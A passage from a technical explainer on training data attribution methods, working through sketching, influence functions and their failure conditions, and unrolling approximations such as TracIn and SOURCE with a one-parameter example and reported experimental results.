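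MAGE also saves less computation than the pass count suggests, because Chen and colleagues count only reverse passes in the budget, while every round also repeats the training run in forward mode. The principal-components method uses the same directions as MAGE in the reverse pass but omits the forward passes, so comparing the two methods isolates the forward passes' effect. On CIFAR-10, the forward passes lower the relative error from 0.53 to 0.49 and raise the LDS from 0.15 to 0.24. The comparison doesn't include TRAK or EK-FAC, the natural alternatives when there are hundreds of measurements.

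Someone who can run only 50 passes may do better to compute gradients for fewer predictions. Measuring 50 test images individually gives the exact gradient for each, with an LDS of about 0.91. The average in the table is only 0.22 because the other 450 images score about 0.15.

A small overall reconstruction error can also hide large errors in individual rows. With 1,000 test images and 500 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's relative error was 0.0045, but the average error per row, relative to that row's own length, was 0.45. For the quarter of images with the longest rows, MAGE and the exact gradients both had an LDS of 0.92. For the quarter with the shortest rows, MAGE's LDS was 0.35, compared with 0.59 for SPELL and 0.88 for the exact gradients. The effects on those images were therefore predictable, but MAGE had used its passes on other images.

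### Differentiating before the question is known

MAGE and SPELL need V, so the measurements must be known before the passes begin. *How to Sketch a Learning Algorithm* (Sam Gunn, 2026) presents a scheme that does all the heavy computation first and accepts any measurement later. Chen and colleagues took their use of forward mode from Gunn's paper.

The simplest version uses only first derivatives. It draws a random direction g, with one independent standard normal number per training example, runs training in forward mode to compute Jg, stores the result, and repeats with new directions. For any later measurement with gradient v, the product v · (Jg) equals the inner product of g with the unknown row vᵀJ. To estimate the effect of deleting a set D of examples, the method multiplies this product by the sum of g's entries over D and averages over the directions. Products of different entries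 of g average to zero and squares average to one, so as the number of directions grows, the result approaches the sum of the row's entries over D, and the predicted change is minus that sum.

With R directions, the noise is about L√(d/R), where L is the length of the row and d is the number of deleted examples. If the entries average nearly zero, deleting d random examples typically has an effect of about L√(d/n), so the noise is √(n/R) times the effect. For n = 50,000 training images and R = 500 directions, the noise is ten times the effect. The method is much more accurate for sets of examples that strongly affect the measurement. If the whole row were concentrated evenly on the deleted examples, the effect would be L√d. The noise would rise by a factor of √2, but with 500 directions it would still be only about 6% of the effect. The method therefore suits deleting a closely related group,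 such as all the documents on one subject, but works poorly for the random removals that the LDS uses.

### Higher-order terms from polynomial arithmetic

Gunn's full scheme also keeps higher derivatives, which describe how the effect of removing one example depends on the others. For n examples there are n² second-order coefficients and n³ third-order ones, too many to compute. But along a single direction there is only one coefficient of each order. Forward mode can compute these together by replacing every number in the training run with a short polynomial.

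The one-parameter run from the earlier sections shows how. Let the first example's weight be 1 − z, where z = 0 is ordinary training and z = 1 is deletion, and carry z through the three steps:

θ₁ = 1 − 0.25z

θ₂ = 1.5 − 0.125z − 0.0625z²

θ₃ = 1.75 + 0.0625z − 0.0625z² − 0.015625z³

The coefficient of z is the exact gradient with its sign reversed, because z measures a reduction. At z = 1, the first-order term alone gives the earlier wrong forecast, a rise of 0.0625. The first- and second-order terms together give a forecast of no change, and adding the third-order term gives the true fall of 0.0156. A neural network's series doesn't end after three terms, so the program drops powers of z above some degree s. Arithmetic on the polynomials takes roughly s log s times as long as ordinary arithmetic.

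For many examples, the program lowers the weights by z times a random direction and combines the results from many directions, as in the first-order version, but the directions must now be complex. Suppose that only the first example has a second-order effect. A real direction then gives the coefficient g₁², and the estimate for deleting the second example multiplies it by g₂². Both are positive and their product averages 1, so the first example's effect is included in the second example's estimate, which should be 0. With complex directions, g₁² takes every angle in the complex plane equally often, so its product with the conjugate of g₂² averages to zero.

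### The stability assumption and its constants

The scheme's guarantee depends on how fast the coefficients shrink. Write ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ for the square root of the sum of the squares of all coefficients of order r. Gunn defines f as α-stable if

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1.

α(B) is finite at every B only if the coefficients eventually shrink faster than any exponential. The condition applies to f as a whole, so the training algorithm can be unstable on its own as long as it is stable when combined with the measurement. If f is stable, then with probability 1 − δ, the predicted output after deleting any chosen set of d examples is off by at most ε · α(4√d). Apart from logarithmic factors in 1/ε, preparation takes log(1/δ)/ε² times as long as ordinary training, and each prediction takes longer than ordinary use of the model by the same factor. Storage also grows by this factor.

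The constants behind these expressions are large. The proof uses 128 · ln(2s/δ)/ε² directions, with s = log₄(2/ε). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, s rounds up to 3 and the number of directions is about 82,000. Each direction needs its own training run with complex polynomials. Retraining a CIFAR-10 model without each of the 50,000 images in turn would take fewer runs.

The error bound is ε times α, so an ε of 0.1 does not mean a 10% error either. In the one-parameter run with only the first weight varying, the three coefficients give α(4) = 1, since 0.0625 · 4² and 0.015625 · 4³ both equal 1. The error bound is then 0.1, while the true effect of the deletion is 0.0156. In general, α(4√d) is at least 4√d times the length of the exact gradient. For 50,000 training examples and ε = 0.1, the error bound is therefore at least about 90 times the typical first-order effect of a random deletion. If a training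 run's exact gradient overflows, as Lee and colleagues found with an 86-million-parameter model, the run has no useful α.

Such bounds are usually pessimistic, and far fewer directions may be enough in practice. Even so, with 500 directions and s = 3, a model with 2 billion parameters would require 24 TB of storage (500 · 3 · 2 billion complex numbers at 8 bytes each). Each prediction would also require running the model on 500 sets of polynomial parameters.

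### What the microgpt experiments test

Gunn argues that stability, unlike the assumptions behind earlier methods, appears compatible with training powerful models. The evidence so far comes from Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a complete language model in one short Python file. The model has one layer and 4,192 parameters, and was trained to generate first names over 1,000 steps, with one name per step. Gunn made the training smoother by replacing ReLU with GELU, a rounded version of it, and by moving Adam's small constant inside the square root and raising it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³.

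One experiment used random directions to estimate the size of the coefficients up to order 100. The size shrank with the order r roughly as 2^(−c · r^1.5) for some constant c, which is fast enough for stability. Gunn didn't measure how this changes with the number of parameters or training examples, and that relationship determines whether the guarantee is meaningful for a large model.

In another experiment, Gunn deleted the 18 names containing the letter x and measured the loss on the name "max". Gunn lowered the names' weights in steps of a tenth, retrained at each step, and compared the losses with the exact Taylor polynomials. The first-order prediction was poor, but adding higher-order terms made it accurate. Predictions from 500 random directions followed the same pattern. The third-order estimate from these directions was closer to the retrained loss than the exact third-order polynomial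 was, which Gunn attributes to chance.

This shows that the scheme can work in a favourable case. The 18 names are closely related to the measurement, so their effect stands out from the noise. The 500 runs are half the number needed to differentiate with respect to each of the 1,000 names separately. The test covers only one deleted set and one measurement, so it gives no LDS to compare with those of MAGE and SPELL.

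Much of the noise disappears if the measurement is known in advance. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, apply Gunn's polynomial arithmetic to the backward pass instead of the forward calculation. The first-order term is then exact for every input, and randomness enters only from the second order on. Under the same kind of stability assumption, the number of model evaluations needed to estimate the effect of every single deletion falls from about log(n)/ε² to √log(1/ε)/ε, which no longer depends on n. They also prove that no algorithm using the same kinds of derivatives can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

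Their inputs are the tokens of a prompt, and each evaluation is one run of a trained model (Llama-3.2-1B in their experiments). If the inputs were training examples instead, each evaluation would be a reverse pass through an entire training run in polynomial arithmetic. It would need checkpoints, which Gunn's forward passes do not need, and it would have to start again for every new measurement.

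## Implicit differentiation: using the minimum instead of the path

Implicit differentiation assumes that training ended at a minimum of the weighted loss and calculates how that minimum moves when an example's weight changes. It needs only the final parameters, while unrolled differentiation needs the optimizer states because it follows the training run step by step.

### Deriving the formula

Let θ*(w) be the parameters that minimize the weighted training loss. The gradient of the loss is zero there:

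Σⱼ wⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ*(w)) = 0

This holds for all weights near **1**, so the derivative of the left side with respect to wᵢ must also be zero. The weight wᵢ affects the left side in two ways. It multiplies ∇ℓᵢ directly, and it moves θ*, which changes all the gradients. The product rule and the chain rule give

∇ℓᵢ(θ*) + H · ∂θ*/∂wᵢ = 0

where H is the Hessian of the whole weighted loss at θ*. Solving for ∂θ*/∂wᵢ and multiplying by the gradient of the measurement gives

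∂f/∂wᵢ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

Researchers usually call this an influence function. Extra weight on example i pulls the parameters along −∇ℓᵢ, and they move until the weighted gradients of all the examples sum to zero again. In a direction of curvature h, each unit of pull moves the parameters by 1/h. The same pull therefore moves them furthest in flat directions, where the rest of the training data constrain them least.

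### Two answers for the one-parameter run

In the one-parameter run, the minimum is at 2, the Hessian is 2, and the first example's gradient at the minimum is 2 − 1 = 1. The measurement is the parameter itself, so its gradient is 1. The formula gives −1 · ½ · 1 = −0.5. Directly differentiating the minimum's location, (w₁ + 3w₂)/(w₁ + w₂), with respect to w₁ also gives −0.5 when both weights are 1.

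The exact gradient of the three-step run was −0.0625. Longer runs come closer to −0.5, but not from the start:

| Steps | θ | Distance of θ from 2 | Unrolled derivative | Its distance from −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.0625 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | −0.219 | 0.281 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 0.002 | −0.490 | 0.010 |

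The parameter gets closer to the minimum at every step, but the derivative first moves away from its limit of −0.5. The derivative's distance from that limit after t steps is (0.5 + t) · 0.5ᵗ. The extra factor of t arises because each step halves the derivative's existing error and adds a new error proportional to θ's distance from the minimum. After ten steps, the parameter's distance from the minimum has fallen by 99.9%, while the derivative's distance from −0.5 has fallen by only 98%.

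Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, named this effect and analysed it for quadratic losses. For gradient descent with learning rate η, they bound the error of the derivative after t steps by the largest value, over all the curvatures h of the loss, of

|1 − ηh|ᵗ⁻¹ · [(1 + (t − 1)ηh) · E₀ + ηtG]

E₀ is the error at the start. For a training example's weight, G is the length of that example's gradient at the starting parameters. In the one-parameter run, E₀ is 0.5, G is 1, and the bound equals the true error at every step.

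According to the bound, a larger learning rate makes the derivative converge faster eventually but lengthens the initial phase in which its error grows. If the loss curves 1,000 times as sharply in one direction as in another and G is zero, then with the learning rate that minimizes the loss fastest, the bound peaks at about 370 times E₀ after about 500 steps. Keeping the learning rate below a certain limit prevents this rise when G is zero, but an example's gradient at the starting parameters is seldom zero. In the one-parameter run, the error rises even though the learning rate is well below that limit.

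Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis beyond quadratic losses to any smooth training step that always brings two different parameter vectors closer together. Their remedy is to leave the early steps out of the derivative. For the four-step run, the backward pass, which starts from the last step, adds −0.1875, −0.0625, 0 and +0.03125. Stopping before the last of these terms gives −0.25, which is closer to −0.5 than the full sum of −0.219. They estimate that differentiating 400 steps instead of 500 also frees enough compute for 300 extra training steps.

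Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. Both papers treat the derivative of the minimum as the true value and the unrolled derivative as an estimate of it. But for someone investigating a model that trained for four steps, −0.219 is the exact derivative, and −0.5 is the derivative at a minimum the model did not reach.

### Has training converged?

The formula holds only if training has converged, the minimum is locally unique, the Hessian is invertible, and the example weights affect the result only through the loss. Deep networks can violate all four of these conditions.

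Developers often stop training before convergence, to save compute or to avoid overfitting. Even very long runs may not converge. Koh and Liang trained a network with only 2,616 parameters, and its training loss was 0.14 after 500,000 steps and 0.12 after another 500,000. When the gradient of the loss is not zero at the final parameters, the equation at the start of the derivation is false.

The formula can also be wrong when the run reaches the minimum exactly, because the derivation requires the run to do so for all nearby weights as well. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the one-parameter run goes from 0 to the minimum at 2 in a single step. For general weights, that step ends at 0.5(w₁ + 3w₂), so the exact derivative with respect to w₁ is +0.5, while the formula gives −0.5. The step reaches the minimum only when w₁ + w₂ = 2 or w₁ + 3w₂ = 0. A second step would bring the exact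 derivative to −0.5.

### Many minima and flat directions

A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data equally well in many ways. Suppose we replace θ in the one-parameter model with the sum of two parameters, a and b. Every point with a + b = 2 is then a minimum. Gradient descent ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), but at (1.5, 0.5) if it starts from (1, 0). The zero-gradient condition can't determine which minimum training reaches, because that depends on the starting point.

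Both rows of the Hessian here are (2, 2), and it has no inverse because the loss is flat along the line of minima. The pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian only along the directions where the loss curves, gives −0.25 for each parameter. These values add up to −0.5, as before.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for SGD on possibly non-convex losses. As training continues, the unrolled derivative of the parameters approaches the pseudoinverse formula plus a component in the flat directions. That component depends on the history of the run and need not converge. It doesn't affect a measurement such as a + b, which is constant along the flat direction, but it can affect a measurement of a alone.

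Their theorem replaces convexity with milder conditions. The learning rate must fall at a suitable rate, and the examples' gradients at the minimum must have no component in the flat directions. Training must also reach a minimum rather than a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. They expect the derivative to diverge near a saddle point. The result concerns the limit of endless training, so it doesn't guarantee that the two derivatives are close after any particular number of steps.

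A Hessian can lack an inverse even at a unique minimum. The loss θ⁴, for example, has its only minimum at zero, where its curvature is zero. If training stops early, the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves downward in some directions. An inverse may then exist, but it no longer describes how a minimum moves. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the plain formula as undefined for over-parametrised networks that have not converged.

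Kinks in the loss cause a related problem, because the second derivative misses the curvature concentrated there. The hinge loss of a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, is two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner. Koh and Liang found that the formula considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples from such a model. When they rounded off the corner for the influence calculation only, the predictions correlated with the results of retraining at 0.95. ReLU units have the same kind of corner.

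### Why schedules and early stopping drop out

The formula contains no learning rate, batch order or number of steps, because none of these changes where the minimum is. In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) note that implicit differentiation can tune settings that change the loss but does not apply straightforwardly to optimizer settings.

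In a real run, these details affect how much an example matters. Many schedules start with a high learning rate and end with a low one. An example used once at a learning rate of 0.1 initially moves the parameters 100 times as far as an example with the same gradient used at 0.001. But the formula gives the two examples the same score if their gradients are the same at the final parameters. Early stopping ends training at a point on the path to the minimum, and a formula derived from the minimum can't describe how that point moves as the example weights change.

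The implicit and exact gradients differ in the sum of their entries. If the weights multiply the whole loss, raising them all by 1% doesn't move the minimum, so the entries from the implicit formula add up to zero. In the one-parameter example, they are −0.5 and +0.5. The exact entries for the three-step run add up to 0.75 because larger weights bring the parameter closer to 2 in the same number of steps.

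### Accuracy when the conditions hold

Some models meet the four conditions. For example, logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has a single minimum, and standard software finds it. The formula then gives the exact derivative, and any remaining error comes from using that derivative to predict the effect of removing training examples entirely.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) measure this error against a slightly better method, the single Newton step, in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (accepted at ICML 2026). Both methods start at the trained model and divide the gradients of the deleted examples by a curvature. The influence function uses the original curvature, while the Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining data. Deleting the first example from the one-parameter problem moves the minimum from 2 to 3. The influence function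 predicts 2 + 1/2 = 2.5. Only half the curvature remains after the deletion, so the Newton step predicts 2 + 1/1 = 3, which is correct. The Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic.

For logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins derive how the errors scale with the number of examples n, the number of parameters d and the number of deleted examples k. They assume normally distributed inputs and values of k and d far below √n. For a random deletion, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

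- the Newton step's error in the parameters is about kd/n²
- the gap between the two methods is about (k^1.5 · d^0.5 + k^0.5 · d^1.5)/n²

When d is much larger than k, the gap is larger than the Newton step's error, so it accounts for most of the influence function's error. The deletion moves the parameters by roughly √(kd)/n in this setting, so the influence function's relative error is about (k + d)/n. With a million examples, 100 parameters and 10 deletions, that is on the order of 0.01%.

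Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof also needs weaker conditions. It requires well-behaved curvature only near the result of the Newton step, whereas previous guarantees, including the 2018 result of Giordano and colleagues, required it over all allowed parameters.

The Newton step is rare in large applications because each deleted set needs its own inverse Hessian. An influence function uses the same inverse for every set and adds up the effects of single examples, but it often underestimates the size of an effect, especially when a model has many parameters. This error affects predicted losses more than rankings. For a network with more parameters than training examples, (k + d)/n is greater than 1 and the theorem's conditions fail, so the analysis gives no reason to expect an accurate prediction.

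### Solving for the inverse

Inverting the Hessian of a model with p parameters takes about p³ operations, or 10²¹ for 10 million parameters. Practical methods avoid this by solving the equation

H s = ∇φ(θ*)

for the vector s. The Hessian is symmetric, so each gradient entry is then −s · ∇ℓᵢ(θ*), which takes one inner product per training example. A new measurement needs a new s, but the training examples' gradients stay the same.

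Conjugate gradients solves the equation by minimizing ½sᵀHs − ∇φ · s, whose gradient, Hs − ∇φ, is zero at the solution. Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product over the training data and moves s along a new direction chosen not to undo earlier progress. With exact arithmetic the method finishes within p iterations, but in practice researchers stop far sooner.

The Neumann series is simpler. It extends the rule 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + … to matrices:

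H⁻¹v = α · [v + (I − αH)v + (I − αH)²v + …]

The series converges if α is small enough and every curvature is positive. In the one-parameter example, with α = 0.25 and v = 1, the terms are 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. Their running totals (0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, ...) approach ½, the inverse of the Hessian.

Lorraine and colleagues show that this series is unrolled differentiation started from the solution. If the one-parameter run begins at 2, the parameter stays there, and extra weight on the first example has a direct effect of −0.25 at every step. The unrolled derivative is −0.25, −0.375 and −0.4375 after the first three steps, and it converges to −0.5. Every step uses the gradient and Hessian at the same parameters, those of the minimum, so the derivative never moves away from −0.5 and the memory doesn't grow with the number of terms.

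Stopping the series early underestimates the inverse Hessian in flat directions. With a curvature of 0.01 and α = 0.1, a thousand terms reach only 63% of the true inverse. But Lorraine and colleagues obtained useful gradients from very few terms when they tuned a second network that altered a classifier's training images. Test accuracy was 94.6% with three terms of the series, 94.7% with three unrolled steps, 94.1% with the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian, and 92.6% without tuning. Conjugate gradients was unstable in this experiment and did no better than the identity. On a small linear problem, conjugate gradients came closer than the series to the true gradient in distance, but the series often matched its direction better.

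On a large dataset, even one Hessian-vector product over all the examples takes a long time. LiSSA, a randomized form of the Neumann series, uses one example or a small batch for each term and averages several repeats. For a logistic regression on 55,000 images, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten repeats of 5,000 single-example products. Those 50,000 products take less computation than one Hessian-vector product over all the images.

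### Making the curvature invertible

Neither solver works reliably when the Hessian has zero or negative eigenvalues. The usual remedy has two parts. The first is damping, which replaces H with H + λI for a small positive number λ. The inverse then scales a direction of curvature h by 1/(h + λ) instead of 1/h. With λ = 0.001, damping hardly changes this factor for a curvature of 1, but reduces it from 100,000 to about 990 for a curvature of 0.00001.

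The second part replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's output but leaves out the curvature of the output as a function of the parameters. Suppose a model outputs θ², the target is 4 and the loss is ½(θ² − 4)². At θ = 1, the true second derivative is (2θ)² + 2(θ² − 4) = 4 − 6 = −2. The Gauss–Newton version keeps only the first term, which is 4. At the minimum θ = 2, where the model fits perfectly, both equal 16. For common losses, the Gauss–Newton Hessian never has negative eigenvalues, so adding any damping makes it invertible.

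Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC, approximates the Gauss–Newton Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. *Influence functions*, a forum article about a method Anthropic applied to language models, gives the clearest step-by-step account. In one layer of a network, let a be the vector of inputs and δ the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output k is aⱼδₖ. Each entry in the layer's part of the Gauss–Newton Hessian is the average product of two such gradients, with labels drawn from the model's predictions.

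K-FAC ignores correlations between layers and assumes that a and δ are independent, so the average of each product becomes the product of two averages, one for the inputs and one for the derivatives. The layer's matrix is then the Kronecker product of two small matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert the layer's matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix has 10¹² entries, while the two small matrices have a million each.

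EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one directly. For a layer with a single weight, the Gauss–Newton curvature is the average of a²δ². If a² = 1 and δ² = 4 on one example, and a² = 3 and δ² = 0 on another, K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 2 · 2 = 4. EK-FAC averages the products and gets (4 + 0)/2 = 2, the correct value. With many weights, EK-FAC is still inexact because K-FAC's directions are approximate.

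In a language model, one text contributes gradients from many related tokens. Anthropic's researchers fitted the two factors as if the tokens were independent, then measured the corrected curvatures using gradients summed over each whole text. They included only the layers that process each token separately, which left out attention.

### Memory and compute compared with unrolling

The implicit formula uses far less memory than REPLAY. For a model with 2 billion parameters, a vector with one 32-bit number per parameter takes 8 GB. Conjugate gradients needs the parameters and about four more vectors of that size, or 40 GB, plus the memory for one Hessian-vector product. REPLAY's checkpoints for 1,000 steps of Adam take up to 720 GB. Implicit differentiation also doesn't require a record of the batch order or deterministic replay, so researchers can apply it to a finished model if they have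 the training data.

The saving in compute is less certain. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) ran LiSSA on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with 10,000 terms and five repeats, or 50,000 Hessian-vector products for each vector. Training the model took about 59,000 steps, so differentiating through every step would have needed about as many products, plus the replay.

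EK-FAC avoids this repeated work by fitting its factors once. Each new measurement then needs only multiplications by small matrices and inner products with the training gradients. Computing the training gradients can still take a lot of compute, since each candidate text needs its own backward pass. Even so, Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that researchers have used influence functions on language models with 52 billion parameters. The largest exact-gradient experiments differentiate small adapters in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

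### Koh and Liang's tests

Koh and Liang first checked the formula on a logistic regression that recognizes handwritten digits. They chose a misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on its loss, and retrained the model without each of them in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

They also showed that the scores can help explain a model's errors. They trained a logistic regression model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children from the training data. Three of those four had returned, and the model wrongly predicted that many other children would too. For one such error, the formula gave the four children 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's parameters had not revealed the problem.

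Koh and Liang's neural-network test used the small, unconverged network described above. With a damping of 0.01, predicted and actual changes in the test loss had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images. This is encouraging, but after removing each image, they trained for 30,000 more steps from the final parameters instead of retraining from scratch. The new models therefore began where the formula takes its derivatives. They also tested only images with large predicted effects, which are the easiest to distinguish from noise.

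Later studies that fully retrained deep networks found much worse agreement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still concludes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

### What damped influence functions predict

Bae and colleagues set out to explain the disagreement. They went from full retraining to the practical formula in five stages, changing one thing at a time:

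1. Retrain from the trained model's parameters instead of the original starting point. The difference is the warm-start gap.
2. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which has the same effect as damping. The difference is the proximity gap.
3. Replace the training loss with an objective that the trained model already minimizes, so that further training has no effect of its own. The difference is the non-convergence gap.
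4. Replace the network and its loss with their local approximations. The difference is the linearization error.
5. Solve the resulting equation approximately with LiSSA. The difference is the solver error.

They deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and measured each difference as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. Output scales differ between tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

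| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
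| Two-layer language model, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The linearization and solver errors are small in every row. Most of the disagreement comes from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps, which arise because implicit differentiation and full retraining compute different quantities. A better solver would do little to improve the prediction of full retraining. The linearization errors are small for single deletions, but they rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed larger fractions of the data.

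The quantity that remains after the third stage is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, and let yᵢ(θ) be the network's output on example i. To reduce the weight of example k by ε, the PBRF takes the parameters that minimize

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θˢ)) − ε · ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to those of the trained model. The second term rewards a higher loss on example k, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. Setting ε = 1/N corresponds to deleting example k.

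Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence. To compute it, treat the loss as a function of the output, draw its tangent at the trained model's output, and measure how far the loss at the new output lies above that tangent:

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

For squared error, the Bregman divergence equals ½(y − yˢ)², so the trained model's own prediction yˢ replaces the true label. When ε is zero, the trained model minimizes the whole objective even if its training was incomplete, so a minimum always exists there. The influence function, computed with the Gauss–Newton Hessian and damping, gives the exact derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0.

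The possible answers differ widely in the one-parameter run. After three steps, the parameter is 1.75 and the first example's gradient is 0.75, so the PBRF's derivative with respect to w₁, without damping, is −0.75/2 = −0.375. The exact gradient of the three-step run is −0.0625, and the derivative of the true minimum is −0.5. All three calculations are correct, but each describes a different procedure for changing the model.

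In five networks trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates of the change in test loss had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF, −0.51 to 0.58 with retraining from the final parameters, and −0.08 to 0.12 with retraining from the original start. With only 20 deletions, two unrelated rankings can easily have a correlation of 0.4 in either direction. Eight of the ten retraining correlations lie within that range, and the other two, 0.58 and −0.51, have opposite signs, so the estimates show no consistent agreement with retraining. Bae and colleagues also retrained from the original start for one and a half times as long as the first training run, so those results include the effects of extra training as well as of the changed training-example weights.

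In another experiment, they partly removed the effects of extra training by comparing further training with and without the chosen example, as Wei and colleagues later did. On the digits, the rank correlation with the influence estimates was 0.53, up from −0.14 for ordinary retraining from the final parameters. On three other datasets, the correlation rose to between 0.52 and 0.75.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, which is not the quantity people usually ask about. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples. A reader of *Influence functions* objected that someone who wants to interpret a model cares about what would have happened without the data, which the PBRF does not describe. Part of this objection was conceded in the same discussion. If some of the data caused a sudden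 change early in training, a calculation around the final parameters will miss their role. Recovering it requires some information about the training path, which is why later methods such as SOURCE return to approximate unrolling.

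## Approximations that shorten or simplify the backward pass

Unrolled differentiation needs an optimizer state and a Hessian-vector product for every training step. Several methods save memory or compute by leaving out part of this calculation while still using information about the training path. For SGD, the exact gradient multiplies each example's direct effect by a factor I − ηH for every later step, and the methods differ mainly in how they treat these factors.

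### TracIn drops the curvature

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu et al., 2020) introduced TracIn, which drops the curvature completely. TracIn is meant to measure how much each training example reduced the loss on a test example during training, rather than what would have happened without that example.

If an SGD step uses example i alone, it changes the measurement by about −ηₜ∇φ(θₜ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ). TracIn adds up these changes over all the steps that use the example. With minibatches, it divides each step's change among the examples in the batch. It replaces every factor I − ηH in the exact formula with I and takes the gradient of the measurement at the current parameters instead of the final ones. Published TracIn scores have the opposite sign, so a positive score means the example reduced the loss.

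The TracIn scores of all the examples add up to approximately the total change in the measurement during training. In the one-parameter run, TracIn gives +0.125 for the first example and +1.625 for the second, which add up to 1.75, the distance the parameter moved. The exact derivatives are −0.0625 and +0.8125. TracIn has the wrong sign for the first example because it counts the early push of 0.25 in full, although later steps shrink it to 0.0625.

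Garima and colleagues argue that their question is better when a dataset contains near copies, because deleting only one may change nothing. However, retraining without all the copies would also show their joint effect, and TracIn doesn't predict the result.

Computing TracIn at every step would require replaying the training run, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the gradients of the training and test examples, as if the model had trained on that training example there. *Simfluence* (2023) points out that the actual step at that checkpoint probably used a different example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

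In a small digit classifier, TracIn's estimate of how each step changed the test loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. The estimate is therefore good for a single step, and its main omission is how later steps alter the effect. Garima and colleagues also gave wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by their estimated influence on their own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. The test shows that TracIn can find unusual examples, but it doesn't measure whether TracIn can predict the effect of removing them.

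Hydra (2021) also sets the Hessian to zero but takes the gradient of the measurement at the end of training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared Hydra with other methods on clothing images and found that an accurate Hessian was important for predicting the results of retraining.

### Keeping only the last steps

Truncated backpropagation calculates the exact contributions of the last K steps and ignores earlier steps, so it needs only K optimizer states. For large models, Hara and colleagues suggested limiting their formula to the last epoch, which still gives every example a score if training uses each one once per epoch. In a single-epoch run, however, any example that appears before the last K steps gets a score of zero, whatever its effect.

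In the one-parameter run, differentiating only the last step gives −0.125 instead of −0.0625. Truncation does little harm in sharply curved directions, because later steps erase early effects there, but it loses most of the early effects in flat directions, where later steps preserve them.

### SOURCE averages within segments

SOURCE, a method by Bae and colleagues, covers the whole training run without following every step. It divides training into a few segments and treats the learning rate, the average Hessian and each example's average gradient as constant within each segment. It also treats the random variation in these quantities as independent from step to step, which isn't strictly true because each step starts from the parameters the last one produced.

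Take a segment of K steps with learning rate η, average Hessian H̄ and average gradient ḡ for example i. The loss is an average over minibatches of B examples from a training set of N. Each step uses example i with probability B/N, so the average direct effect per step is

−(η/B) · (B/N) · ḡ = −(η/N) · ḡ

An effect that already exists at the start of the segment passes through K identical factors. For a small learning rate, their product is close to a matrix exponential:

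S = (I − ηH̄)ᴷ ≈ exp(−ηKH̄)

The direct effects within the segment pass through between 0 and K − 1 factors, so they form a geometric series:

−(η/N) · [I + (I − ηH̄) + … + (I − ηH̄)ᴷ⁻¹] ḡ = −(1/N) · (I − S)H̄⁻¹ḡ

Write r for (I − S)H̄⁻¹ḡ. With three segments, the derivative of the final parameters is then approximately

−(1/N) · (r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁)

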